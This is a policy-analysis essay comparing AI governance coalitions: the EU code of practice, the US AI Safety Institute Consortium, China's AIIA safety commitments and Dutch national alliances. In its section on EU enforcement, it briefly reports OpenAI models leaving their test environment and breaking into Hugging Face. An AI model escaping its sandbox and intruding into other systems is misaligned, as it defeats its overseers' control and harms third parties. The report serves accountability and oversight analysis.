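The code's treatment of discrimination is the best evidence for the campaigners' case. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained documents in which Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask that assessing the risk of discrimination become optional. The next draft made that change. The shared wording shows that the companies coordinated, or at least copied from the same source.

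But those papers went to national governments, so they don't show that the workshops decided the outcome. The chairs may also have had a legal reason. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, but much weaker systems can also discriminate. The AI Office had already noted in the December draft that parts of the risk list might belong in separate guidelines.

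The changes on copyright give the campaigners' argument more support. The March draft replaced a duty to check other people's datasets for copyright problems with a duty to "make reasonable efforts" to get information about them. An AI governance specialist told the campaigners that industry's resistance on external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

The outcome on external evaluation is evidence against a simple link between companies' access and weaker clauses. Companies opposed external evaluation and had the same access to the chairs, yet it became one of the strongest parts of the chapter. Perhaps they used their influence on copyright instead. Corporate Europe Observatory's report also has no evidence of what companies wanted on whistleblowers or publication, the other clauses that became weaker.

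A better test would use the minutes of the provider workshops. If the chairs accepted far more of the requests companies raised there than of those they made only in writing, that would suggest that access had an effect. Researchers would also need to know who else had made the same requests. On the available evidence, industry pressure probably contributed to the weaker clauses on discrimination and copyright, but nobody has shown how much the special access added.

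Companies' threat not to sign may have mattered more. The threat should have been weak, because a company that refused would still have to comply with the AI Act. But Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some in the EU judged the code's success by whether large companies signed it. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the large companies, so they had to be given enough to make them sign. The Act could protect the code from being weakened only as far as the Commission was willing to publish a code that the companies rejected and enforce the Act anyway.

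Civil society groups had less leverage. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them. After the March draft, rights groups and eight current or former members of the European Parliament protested, and the chairs then made screening for risks to fundamental rights compulsory. As with Google and Microsoft, the change followed a request, but this doesn't prove that the request caused it.

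### The signatories

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the whole code by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, the only one of the largest companies to do so according to Torchio and Goodger's count that September.

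Meta announced its refusal in February, five months before the final text existed, so the refusal is weak evidence about the final wording. xAI's choice is more informative. It accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks and rejected the other two, which fits the insiders' view that copyright was the greater obstacle. Companies that were already testing their models and publishing safety frameworks may have found the safety chapter fairly easy to accept.

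The AI Office also offered signatories a one-year grace period for new models and more leniency when considering fines. This made signing attractive without changing the code's text, but it delayed any check on whether companies were keeping their promises.

### The exemption for energy data

The code may be weaker than the Act on energy reporting. The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, including during development, but the code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman that an exemption for missing energy data made the law's requirement unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

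The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026). The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. Anjinho asked the Commission to explain why it couldn't assess individual parts (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

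If the Commission is right, a clause that falls short of the law can stay in the code because the rest of the code is good. This is a weakness of approving a negotiated text as a package. Anjinho closed the inquiry in October, and the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) describes the result as encouragement rather than an order.

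### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, says the Office expected them to have signed the code or to be complying in another way. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so a company's employees can go to the regulator directly.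 This partly makes up for the weaker protections in the code.

These steps show that enforcement has begun, but not how well companies comply. The code treats what companies send to the AI Office as confidential, and the public summaries are limited, so outsiders have little to check.

An incident in July 2026 raised doubts about reporting under the code. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post". The code gave OpenAI five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI may have sent the AI Office a confidential report that Benifei didn't know about. If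 it didn't, it would clearly have broken one of the code's more precise commitments.

The regulator is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Torchio and Goodger put the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute at about 250 in 2025, though that covers a whole institute rather than one unit. By October, critics were faulting the pace and resources of the Commission's enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The code's long lists of evaluations and reports will protect people only if someone has the time to read them and the expertise to find the gaps.

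### The standards committee and the cost of delay

The Commission left the technical details of the Act's rules for high-risk systems to two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers, which is more legal protection than a signatory gets from the code.

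In a sample of 143 members of JTC 21, 55 percent came from companies and consultancies. The committee works by consensus, while the code had independent drafters who could settle disputes themselves. The committee's job was also harder in some respects, because it had to write technical specifications for many kinds of product rather than commitments for a few developers.

The standards were due in 2025 but ran well past their deadline. The Commission cited their absence when it proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and the EU agreed to the postponement through the AI Omnibus.

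| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

Delaying a rule can weaken safety as much as softening its wording, even if the duties stay the same. Suppose a rule would prevent 100 wrongful job rejections a month. Delaying it by 16 months would allow 1,600 of them. A rule that began on time but was 20 percent weaker would allow 20 a month, and would take 80 months to do as much harm. The Act adds to the harm from delay because it largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin, unless their developers later change the design significantly.

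Some companies on the committee wanted the standards early so that they could design products around them, and rushed standards might have been worse, so the delay doesn't prove that companies were stalling. The late standards also didn't force the EU to postpone, because the Act allows the Commission to write its own specifications when standards bodies don't deliver.

The committee does most of its work in private, so outsiders have had trouble judging who was responsible for which outcomes. In November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to make this work more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

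The code was also late, but its delay did far less damage. The delay lasted ten weeks and ended before the duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the chairs could finish without everyone's agreement. In JTC 21, members who disagreed could prolong the talks, and the EU then moved the legal deadline to accommodate them. A coalition whose slow progress can postpone the law has much more influence over the fallback than it has in the bargaining model, even if none of its members asks for a weaker rule.

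## The US AI Safety Institute Consortium

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium was a group of companies, universities, nonprofits and public bodies that helped the US government work out how to test and measure AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, announced it in November 2023 under President Biden and named the first members in February 2024. Under President Trump, NIST gave the group a new purpose and, in May 2026, renamed it the NIST AI Consortium. Many organisations belonged both before and after the change, so the case helps to separate the effect of a coalition's members from that of its convener.

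### The first members

NIST's founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), linked the consortium to efforts to create "safe and trustworthy" AI. Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at NIST, invited all organisations "interested in AI safety" to apply. Taylor also described the agency's job as helping industry understand how to manage the risks of its products, so NIST intended the consortium to serve companies from the start.

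NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). Its first membership list had 224 organisations. Of these, 117 were companies and 13 were business associations, which together made up 58 percent. Another 38 were universities or their research centres (17 percent), 52 were other nonprofits (23 percent) and three were public bodies (1 percent). The remaining one, FISTA, is hard to classify.

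This count includes each organisation once. Its "other nonprofits" include civil rights groups, a trade union institute and research organisations such as RAND, so civil society in the narrow sense made up less than 23 percent of the total. Industry had a larger share than in the EU's expert group.

### A separate contract for each member

Every member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal agency and an outside partner share staff, equipment and knowledge, but the agency can't pay the partner. Members offer technical expertise and can also contribute models, data or meeting space.

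NIST sets the consortium's scope and tells applicants that activities may change with the government's priorities. Because each contract is between NIST and a single organisation, a member can accept new terms or leave, but can't block them for everyone else. No member's consent is needed to set the mandate, so Underdal's law doesn't apply to it. However, NIST has little power over the members, since companies are free to ignore any guidelines the consortium produces.

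### Work before the change

The original consortium worked in five areas: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), and the safety and security of models. Members met in person for the first time in December 2024, when there were more than 290 of them. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes three pieces of work that they presented:

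- They had findings on a voluntary template that organisations could use to share information about how they manage AI risks.
- They had studied how to evaluate whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. This covered what the model can do, who might misuse it and how, and the design of the tests.
- They had assessed the difficulties of protecting models from deliberate misuse when companies offer them as an online service.

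All this was precautionary, but it consisted of findings and next steps rather than finished standards. Outsiders have had little other evidence to assess. NIST had promised "open and transparent" work but did not publish records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. We therefore know that the first mandate prioritized safety, but we don't know how much it would have improved safety.

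### The new mandate

In January 2025, three days after taking office, President Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. That March, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the consortium's members a revised agreement. NIST had reportedly dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills that members should contribute, and told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

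NIST's lists of the expertise it wants from applicants support the report of the deletions. In its 2023 invitation to apply, NIST named AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness and red-teaming, among other kinds. The current list includes none of these five, though it does include governance, security vulnerabilities, testing methods and explainability. The lists don't show which terms NIST removed in 2025 and which it removed later. The current invitation doesn't mention ideological bias.

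Safety researchers can still join under the shortened list of skills, and several safety organisations are still members. But the list shows applicants what the convener is looking for, and a specialist in discrimination would now see little reason to apply.

The consortium's parent body changed in the same direction when the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in mid-2025. The center is still responsible for evaluating the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Its new duties include ensuring "US dominance of international AI standards" and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries, as quoted by Tech Policy Press.

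In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended using the consortium to develop a new science of measurement that would promote AI. NIST (2026) acted on this recommendation in a notice of 29 May 2026, which cited the plan and the January 2025 order. NIST said the consortium's work would now help "promote the development and use of AI". The group would continue some earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation, adoption and promoting the use of American AI systems.

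A later order changed the consortium's vocabulary but not its tasks. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so NIST now asks applicants for expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology". Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use the old term.

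### The six task groups

The renamed consortium has six task groups:

- The zero drafts group writes early versions of standards for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. Private standards bodies then take over the drafts.
- The annotation group is building tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for a NIST programme called ARIA.
- The evaluation and measurement group looks for gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI.
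- The BENGAL group, short for Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack.
- The documentation group writes templates for describing data, models, systems and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group shares methods for measuring and evaluating AI that are relevant to those fields. NIST restarted it from the old consortium.

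Most of these tasks could have appeared under the old mandate. Studying how models leak secrets is a precaution, even though NIST says BENGAL is meant to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. A hospital or a bank would also want to know about such faults before buying a system. Neither version of the consortium could make a company withdraw a model that tested poorly.

The losses are mainly in the topics the groups leave out. Synthetic content and red-teaming no longer have groups of their own. BENGAL has the word "bias" in its name, but none of the four problems that NIST assigns to it is discrimination. The annotation group could still take up discrimination when it assesses the effects of AI, but its published task does not require this. Discrimination has lost its secure place while a catastrophic risk has kept one, as also happened in the EU's code of practice.

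### Output since the relaunch

In its July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August. The consortium's public pages, some of which NIST updated in late October, list the members, the task groups and the terms for applicants, but no results. Three months is a short time for technical work, so the lack of published results is weak evidence of whether the groups will be productive.

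Outsiders will also find it hard to follow the consortium's work. NIST gives members the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes but doesn't promise to publish it. The agency has yet to set the requirements for classified and national security work, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*. There are good reasons to keep some tests for biological weapons secret, but those reasons don't apply to a template for describing a dataset.

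The interruption may have done more harm than the new wording. NIST expected full activity to resume twenty months after the first plenary meeting, and its reference to "restarting" the chemical and biological group implies that the group had stopped. In the same period, several developers were adding safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Companies and the renamed institute could still run their own tests in the meantime, so the interruption set back work on shared methods but did not stop all testing.

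### Members who stayed and members who left

Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes in 2026, but they did not have to reapply. NIST updated its membership list on 20 October. The table compares that list with the one from February 2024, with both sorted by the same rules. A few organisations could fit in more than one row, so small differences mean little.

| Type of member | February 2024 | October 2026 | 2024 members no longer listed |
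|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 (52%) | 97 (52%) | 52 |
| Business associations | 13 (6%) | 13 (7%) | 1 |
| Universities | 38 (17%) | 41 (22%) | 8 |
| Other nonprofits | 52 (23%) | 33 (18%) | 26 |
| Public bodies | 3 (1%) | 2 (1%) | 2 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 224 | about 187 | 89 |

The consortium is about a third smaller than it was in December 2024. About a fifth of the universities on the first list are no longer members, compared with 44 percent of the companies and half of the other nonprofits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all remain.

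The nonprofits no longer on the list include many that work on rights and present harms, such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Data & Society, UnidosUS, the civil rights centre of the Leadership Conference Education Fund and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation. Most of those known for work on catastrophic risks are still listed, including the Center for AI Safety, METR and Redwood Research. The Future of Life Institute has been added. But SecureBio, which works on biological threats, is gone, while the Center for Democracy and Technology and the National Fair Housing Alliance remain.

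NIST gives no reasons or dates for the departures. Some organisations may have lost interest during the long pause, or may still be negotiating the amendment. Others no longer exist in their old form, such as the security company Robust Intelligence, which Cisco, itself a member, bought in 2024. A protest by rights groups wouldn't explain why Visa and Wells Fargo are missing.

More than 50 names are new since February 2024, including xAI, Oracle and the defence companies Boeing, Lockheed Martin and RTX. These members didn't necessarily join because of the new mandate. The consortium admitted dozens of organisations during 2024, when safety was still its stated purpose, and the two lists don't show when each one joined.

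The silence of the members who stayed is weak evidence that they approve. The amended agreement limits what members may say publicly about the consortium to a short statement supplied by NIST, which includes a disclaimer that the agency doesn't endorse any product. Members may repost NIST's announcements, but they must send it drafts of outside pieces, such as opinion articles, for clearance. These rules sensibly aim to stop companies from advertising membership as a government seal of approval, but they also make it difficult for members to criticise the consortium. By contrast, Access Now was able to publish its complaints about the Partnership on AI when it left.

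### Membership as a cause

The change of government explains the consortium's turn from safety to innovation and adoption better than industry membership does. Companies and their associations held 58 percent of the places in 2024, when the mandate was safety, and hold 59 percent now, so a large industry presence was not enough to turn the consortium towards promotion. The timing also counts against membership as the cause, because the consortium closed to new applicants in December 2024 and Trump signed the order behind the new direction the following month.

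Membership matters more in some coalitions than in others. Seats gave companies more leverage in the EU's expert group, where members wrote the text and the Commission wanted them to stay. Seats in the American consortium carried no power over its mandate, so even a majority of safety groups could not have preserved that mandate. Membership may still affect what the task groups produce within NIST's limits, and their first drafts will be better evidence of that than the two membership lists.

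The comparison also doesn't rule out industry influence over the change. Companies that wanted a different policy could lobby the new administration directly, and the largest have closer contact with it than a seat among nearly 200 members provides. For example, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) covers an accord on superintelligence between the White House and six developers. The evidence suggests that the convener was the immediate cause of the change, but doesn't show who persuaded it.

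A mandate written into law would have been harder to change. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to maintain the Advisory Forum and balance its membership, and the Commission can't remove those duties by sending members an amendment. Legislators can still rewrite the law, as the EU did when it postponed the rules on high-risk systems, but they have to do it in public and win a vote.

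## China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is a Chinese industry body founded in 2017. Its full Chinese name translates as "China AI Industry Development Alliance", and its original task was to develop the industry. In December 2024 it published six safety commitments, which 17 companies signed. AIIA represents an industry, unlike the American consortium, which works for a government agency and doesn't represent its members. A state academy runs AIIA's office.

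### State corporatism

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, is the alliance's secretariat. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. The ministry guides the alliance's work, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025).

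Schmitter distinguished two forms of corporatism. In societal corporatism, unions and employers organise themselves and become strong enough that the state has to bargain with them. In state corporatism, the government licenses the body that speaks for an industry and steers what it says.

AIIA resembles state corporatism, although it isn't the companies' only channel to officials. Companies with direct access to senior leaders have little need for an alliance to represent them. For example, Singer notes that Premier Li Qiang invited the chief executive of DeepSeek, a leading AI developer, to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report.

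Independent groups have a much smaller role. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) finds that the global AI governance framework China promotes emphasises state control and gives limited attention to nongovernmental actors. All signatories of AIIA's commitments are companies, including the state-owned China Mobile and a subsidiary of China Telecom, which is also state-owned. AIIA is therefore closer to a partnership between government and industry than to a full multistakeholder coalition.

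Underdal's law would attribute a weak AIIA text to the reluctance of an indispensable company. Under state corporatism, a company that refused to sign could lose goodwill with its own regulator, so the same text might instead reflect what the ministry wanted.

The alliance's texts can also lead to law. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials wrote recommendations and a self-discipline pledge for the industry. Singer says these became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. As with the EU's ethics guidelines, voluntary promises came before binding rules. But this doesn't show that companies shaped the rules, since officials led the working groups from the start.

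### The six commitments

The companies that signed the commitments on 24 December 2024 included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, did not sign. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, called the commitments the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had taken.

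Singer thinks the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which other companies had made at the Seoul summit that May, directly inspired the Chinese text. Some of the wording is identical, but the promises differ in important ways.

| Subject | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Name a safety leader, set up a specialised team and define "realistic" risk baselines | Set thresholds for severe risks and hold back systems whose risks can't be sufficiently reduced |
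| Testing | Red-team models before each release or update, with priority to reasoning and to uses such as healthcare and finance | Red-team models for severe threats |
| Data | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and control access to it | Less detailed |
| Infrastructure | Monitor hardware and software, simulate attacks and plan for emergencies | Protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model |
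| Transparency | Describe each model's capabilities, limits and risks | Also publish a framework for handling severe risks |
| Research | Study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and share the findings | Study the risks of advanced models |

In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA)'s *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contain no such promise, which is the largest difference between the two sets of commitments. If tests showed that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon, a Seoul signatory would have to reduce the risk or withhold the model, while an AIIA signatory would have to follow its own procedure for reducing risks but could release the model even if the procedure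 failed. The AIIA signatory might not discover the danger at all, since weapons aren't among the priorities for testing.

Singer suggests that the government saw red lines as too restrictive when it wanted AI to boost the economy and wanted to reassure companies after an earlier crackdown on technology firms. That explanation fits state corporatism. Reluctance among the companies explains less, because Zhipu had already accepted the stricter promise in Seoul, though its acceptance doesn't show whether the other 16 companies were willing.

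The Chinese text is stronger than the Seoul commitments on data security but weaker on catastrophic risks. It also calls for safety measures when companies release models openly, which matters because anyone can download many leading Chinese models. Concordia AI counted only three Chinese companies among the Seoul signatories, so the AIIA text was an advance for at least 14 of its 17 signatories, which had made no such promise before.

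### The July 2025 disclosures

CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments. It asked for details of their safety teams and test datasets, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as examples.

The results appeared that July. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, says that 18 companies disclosed 43 practices, including how they organised their safety teams, tested their models and responded to emergencies. There were 22 signatories by then, and still 22 in January 2026. The newcomers were Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, which are better known for phones, network equipment and cybersecurity than for advanced models.

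If each of the 18 companies had described one practice for each of the six commitments, there would have been 108 entries instead of 43. A single entry may cover several companies, so the lower count doesn't prove that any company skipped a commitment. The entries are also brief, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found them "relatively generic" and said they gave little insight into what individual companies did.

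CAICT doesn't claim to have verified the disclosures. Its report describes verification as future work, perhaps through controlled tests or work with third parties. CAICT also thanks Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and China Mobile, all signatories, for their help with the report. That is normal for an industry study, but it means the report can't serve as an independent audit.

### The revised text and the missing signatures

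On 26 July 2025, CAICT and several research institutions released a revised text, the *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), or "China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework", at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They issued it in the name of the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions.

The first five commitments stayed almost the same. Under the sixth, companies should now assess how people could abuse AI in "high-risk scenarios" and prevent such abuse. However, the drafters removed the references to bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements, which appeared nowhere else in the commitments. The change therefore strengthened protection against misuse but weakened the text on discrimination and loss of control.

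The drafters also didn't say which scenarios they meant. At the same event, Yu warned publicly that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, so CAICT knew of the danger. A new seventh commitment combines international cooperation on safety with wider use of AI and training in AI skills, which adds some promotion of AI to a safety pledge.

Observers disagree about what this document was. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treated it as a second round of commitments and called DeepSeek's absence conspicuous. Others see it as a plan for AIIA's follow-up work and say nobody had yet asked companies to sign.

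The published text doesn't fully support either reading. It is written as a pledge, with promises in the first person, rather than as a schedule of tasks. But it lists no company signatures, so DeepSeek's absence doesn't show that it refused to sign. CAICT said it would next work with signatories to carry out the framework through disclosures and testing. It also continued to count signatures for the December 2024 commitments, which DeepSeek had signed. Until companies sign the revised text by name, the 2024 commitments are the better basis for judging them.

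### The China AI Safety and Development Association

CnAISDA began in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Its eight founding members, none of them companies, were Tsinghua University, Peking University, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three AI laboratories with state or academic backing, CAICT, and another think tank under the same ministry. CnAISDA's representatives describe it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere.

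*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concludes that the institute's main purpose is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British institute, it doesn't test advanced models itself, though several members do. Because it is a network, the government also doesn't have to choose one institution over its rivals. The second think tank mostly promotes industrial development, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to balance the members who care most about safety.

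They still see the association as a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks. It gives a public platform to people with access to the government, such as Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist. In July 2025 an official from China's economic planning agency confirmed that the members had founded it with government support.

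The same researchers later gave a less hopeful account in AI Frontiers, writing that the association had no dedicated staff or budget and had taken little substantive action on global risks. The two articles largely agree on the facts and differ more in how much weight they give to the association's future influence, which Singer and colleagues expected to come mainly through its members.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's work offers some support for that expectation. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that defines red lines and earlier warning signs for dangers such as biological weapons, deception and self-replication. They then tested 18 models against it. CnAISDA's founding document had also called for early-warning thresholds for catastrophic risks, but the company commitments issued in the association's name included none, even though one of its members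 already had a detailed set. The association's experts have had more success publishing ideas than getting companies to commit to them.

### New work in 2026

AIIA has since turned to agents. After the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer, the alliance began collecting good practices from cloud providers and running security tests, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Starting with cloud providers is sensible because one change to their default settings can protect many customers. Thirteen companies had already signed a separate set of AIIA commitments on agents.

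CAICT also launched a new round of safety evaluations in 2026, including one of how independently AI can write code. The programme began in April 2024 with help from AIIA and more than 30 organisations. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the translation newsletter ChinAI, reports that CAICT's programme had been "the clear standout" among three Chinese evaluations for regular updates, and partly credits AIIA, which gets companies to take part. This is the best evidence that an alliance founded to promote an industry has been useful for safety, since a small research group would have found it harder to recruit those companies.

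But a good score may partly reflect censorship. Singer and colleagues say that Chinese evaluations cover both dangerous chemistry and outputs that the government considers harmful to China's image. Ten of the 17 original signatories contributed to a set of standards on AI safety, according to the China Media Project. One set of sample questions, marketed as a supplement to those standards, tests whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. A model that passes may be better at censorship without being any less dangerous, and censorship itself harms rights.

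The government has meanwhile addressed loss of control, the risk that no longer appears in the company pledge. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, warns that AI systems are beginning to improve themselves and may develop beyond human prediction and control. It also calls innovation the "first priority". If officials want companies to promise more about loss of control, they can readily ask through AIIA.

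### Independent evidence of compliance

Nobody outside the alliance has published a company-by-company check of the AIIA commitments. The nearest evidence concerns the Seoul commitments, whose stricter text was evidently not enough to change what the Chinese signatories did. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of these companies had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though it also called compliance elsewhere patchy.

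In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* named five companies, all American or British, that had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. This is consistent with the view that binding laws lead companies to do more on safety than pledges do, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies broke the AIIA commitments, which don't require such a framework.

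Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* provides more direct evidence about models. In May 2026, Concordia AI's monitoring project found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, the project's risk measures had risen severalfold. These results come from outside the companies and describe how models behave, but they don't show whether the companies kept their promises.

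Individual companies have also taken precautions. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported that ByteDance, whose cloud business had signed the commitments, had a new safety department. Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Concordia AI also reported that Kimi had limits on helping with cyberattacks, though its developer, Moonshot, was not among the 22 signatories. Companies may be responding to regulators, customers or more capable models, so we can't credit these steps to AIIA.

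The alliance advanced safety modestly. It got most of China's leading developers to accept duties that few had accepted before, and it helped CAICT test their models. It did not ask them to limit what they released. Outsiders could check at least one promise without special access by comparing what each signatory published about its models' risks and limits before and after December 2024, and doing the same for Moonshot. Checking the promises on safety teams and red-teaming would require someone independent to inspect the companies.

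## National AI alliances in the Netherlands and Singapore

The Netherlands AI Coalition and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation are national partnerships between government and industry. The Dutch coalition began in 2019 to speed up AI development and use. The Singaporean foundation began in 2023 and concentrates on tools for testing AI, so its subject is closer to that of the American consortium. Both governments wanted more use of AI, so comparing the two partnerships makes it easier to see the effect of a narrower mission.

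### The founders of the Dutch coalition

According to NL AIC, the coalition's founders in October 2019 were the employers' federations VNO-NCW and MKB-Nederland, the Ministry of Economic Affairs, the research organisation TNO, a team representing the digital sector, and the companies Philips, Ahold Delhaize, IBM and Seedlink. The founders included no trade union, consumer organisation or rights group. A corporatist bargain would normally include unions as well as employers' federations.

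The founders called AI "a powerful tool for maintaining and expanding our international competitiveness" and for solving social problems. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the government's AI strategy of the same year also began with encouraging adoption by companies and public bodies. Promoting AI was therefore the coalition's purpose from the start, and we don't need capture to explain it.

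The coalition grew from 65 organisations to about 500, which TNO Vector describes as companies, nongovernmental organisations, public authorities and research institutes. Participants contribute money and work, and commit to a "human-centered approach to AI", according to NL AIC's *Participation information*. They also commit to a programme for strengthening Dutch AI. A charity that wanted the police to use less AI could join, but it would contribute to a programme with a different aim.

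### AiNed and the ELSA labs

AiNed, the coalition's investment programme, started in 2021. According to the iSHARE Foundation, a coalition member, the government's National Growth Fund selected it to receive €276 million. This is the amount allocated, which may differ from what AiNed spent. The programme promotes the development and use of AI in Dutch business and government, partly through grants, according to the IT news site Computable. For example, a funding call in March 2024 offered €3.55 million to small and medium-sized firms (Security Delta's *Nederlandse AI Coalitie (NL AIC)*).

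AiNed also supports ELSA labs, which study the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI. These labs are the clearest example of precaution in the coalition's published plans. The table sorts the main headings of the coalition's first agenda (in NL AIC's *65 organizations are joining forces to put the Netherlands on the map*), AiNed, and the current agenda (in AIC4NL's *AI Coalition for the Netherlands*).

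| Plan | Development, skills and adoption | Ethical, legal and safety work | Could be either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agenda, 2019 | Skills; research and innovation; data sharing; new companies | None | Social acceptance and inclusion |
| AiNed, from 2021 | Innovation and learning labs; support for smaller firms | ELSA labs | None |
| Agenda for 2025–2027 | Wider reach; technological transformation | None | Societal issues |

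Eight of the 11 headings promote AI, one is mainly precautionary and two are ambiguous. "Inclusion" might mean preventing discrimination, while "acceptance" suggests persuading people to welcome the technology. The count shows what the coalition emphasised but not how it divided its money, since one ELSA lab could cost more than several training courses. Some of the research could also concern safety.

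The coalition also aimed to achieve high-impact AI innovations in at least ten sectors within three years, a goal it could have met without preventing any harm.

An ELSA lab can protect people if it examines a system early enough to change it. For example, if researchers found that software for identifying households in debt wrongly flagged recent migrants, the developers could remove the data responsible before any council used the software. Researchers who share a programme with developers may hear about such a project sooner than outside critics would. But they may also come to ask only how to introduce a system responsibly, not whether to introduce it. The best evidence that the labs are valuable would be systems that developers redesigned or abandoned on the labs' advice.

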